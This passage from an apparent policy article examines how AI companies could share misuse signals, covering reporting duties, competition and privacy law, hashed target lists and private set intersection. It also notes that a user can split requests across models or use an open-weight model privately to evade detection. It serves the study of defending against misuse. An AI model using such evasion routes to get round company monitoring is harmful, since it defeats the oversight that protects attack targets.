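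AI companies therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, as OpenAI did with the British Columbia woman's conversations. A general duty to report would reduce that discretion, but it could produce millions of weak reports. Banks already file 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year, and they know much more about their customers than AI companies usually do.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks, and it includes an exemption from competition law. It would cover an attacker's internet address, but not most conversations about fraud. It has also been unreliable, since it lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily the following month.

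Outside such protections, competition law makes it risky for rivals to act together. If the largest AI companies agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. They would be safer sharing facts and deciding separately, which would also protect innocent users. But the facts can be commercially sensitive, since a company could use a safety exchange to identify its competitors' customers.

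Privacy law is another obstacle. European law requires a legal basis for passing personal data to another company. American law restricts when communications services may disclose the contents of people's messages, but it is unsettled how far this applies to conversations with an AI model.

### Finding a common trace

Even with a better legal footing, AI companies would find it harder than banks to connect their records. When money moves from one bank to another, both record the same transfer. But if a user takes an answer from one AI model and gives it to another, neither company necessarily has a record of the connection, and the two requests may not resemble each other.

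The companies would have to look for something else that the fragments share, such as a payment card, an internet address or the computer system that the user wants to attack. They could exchange coded lists of suspicious targets and investigate only the matches. Simple codes would not protect these lists well. The older, still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could encode them all and see which were on the list. Better methods reveal only the entries that two lists share. BIS mentions one, private set intersection, but did not test it.

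A match would be a reason to investigate but would not prove misuse. Many programmers use models from several companies on the same system, and a security firm might do so in an authorised test. As Hertha found with banks, the companies would also have to tell each other how their investigations ended to learn which matches involved misuse.

Sharing bans between AI companies would do more harm than sharing clues. If one company wrongly banned a security researcher and the others followed, the researcher could lose access to all the best models at once. A capable attacker banned by the same companies could continue with an open-weight model.

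Open-weight models also limit what AI companies can find by sharing information. The companies can compare only the fragments that reach them, and an organiser can keep the most revealing ones on a private computer that runs such a model. A bank that stays out of a sharing scheme still needs a licence and must keep records that the police can ask for, whereas a person running a model privately needs no licence and may leave no record outside that computer.
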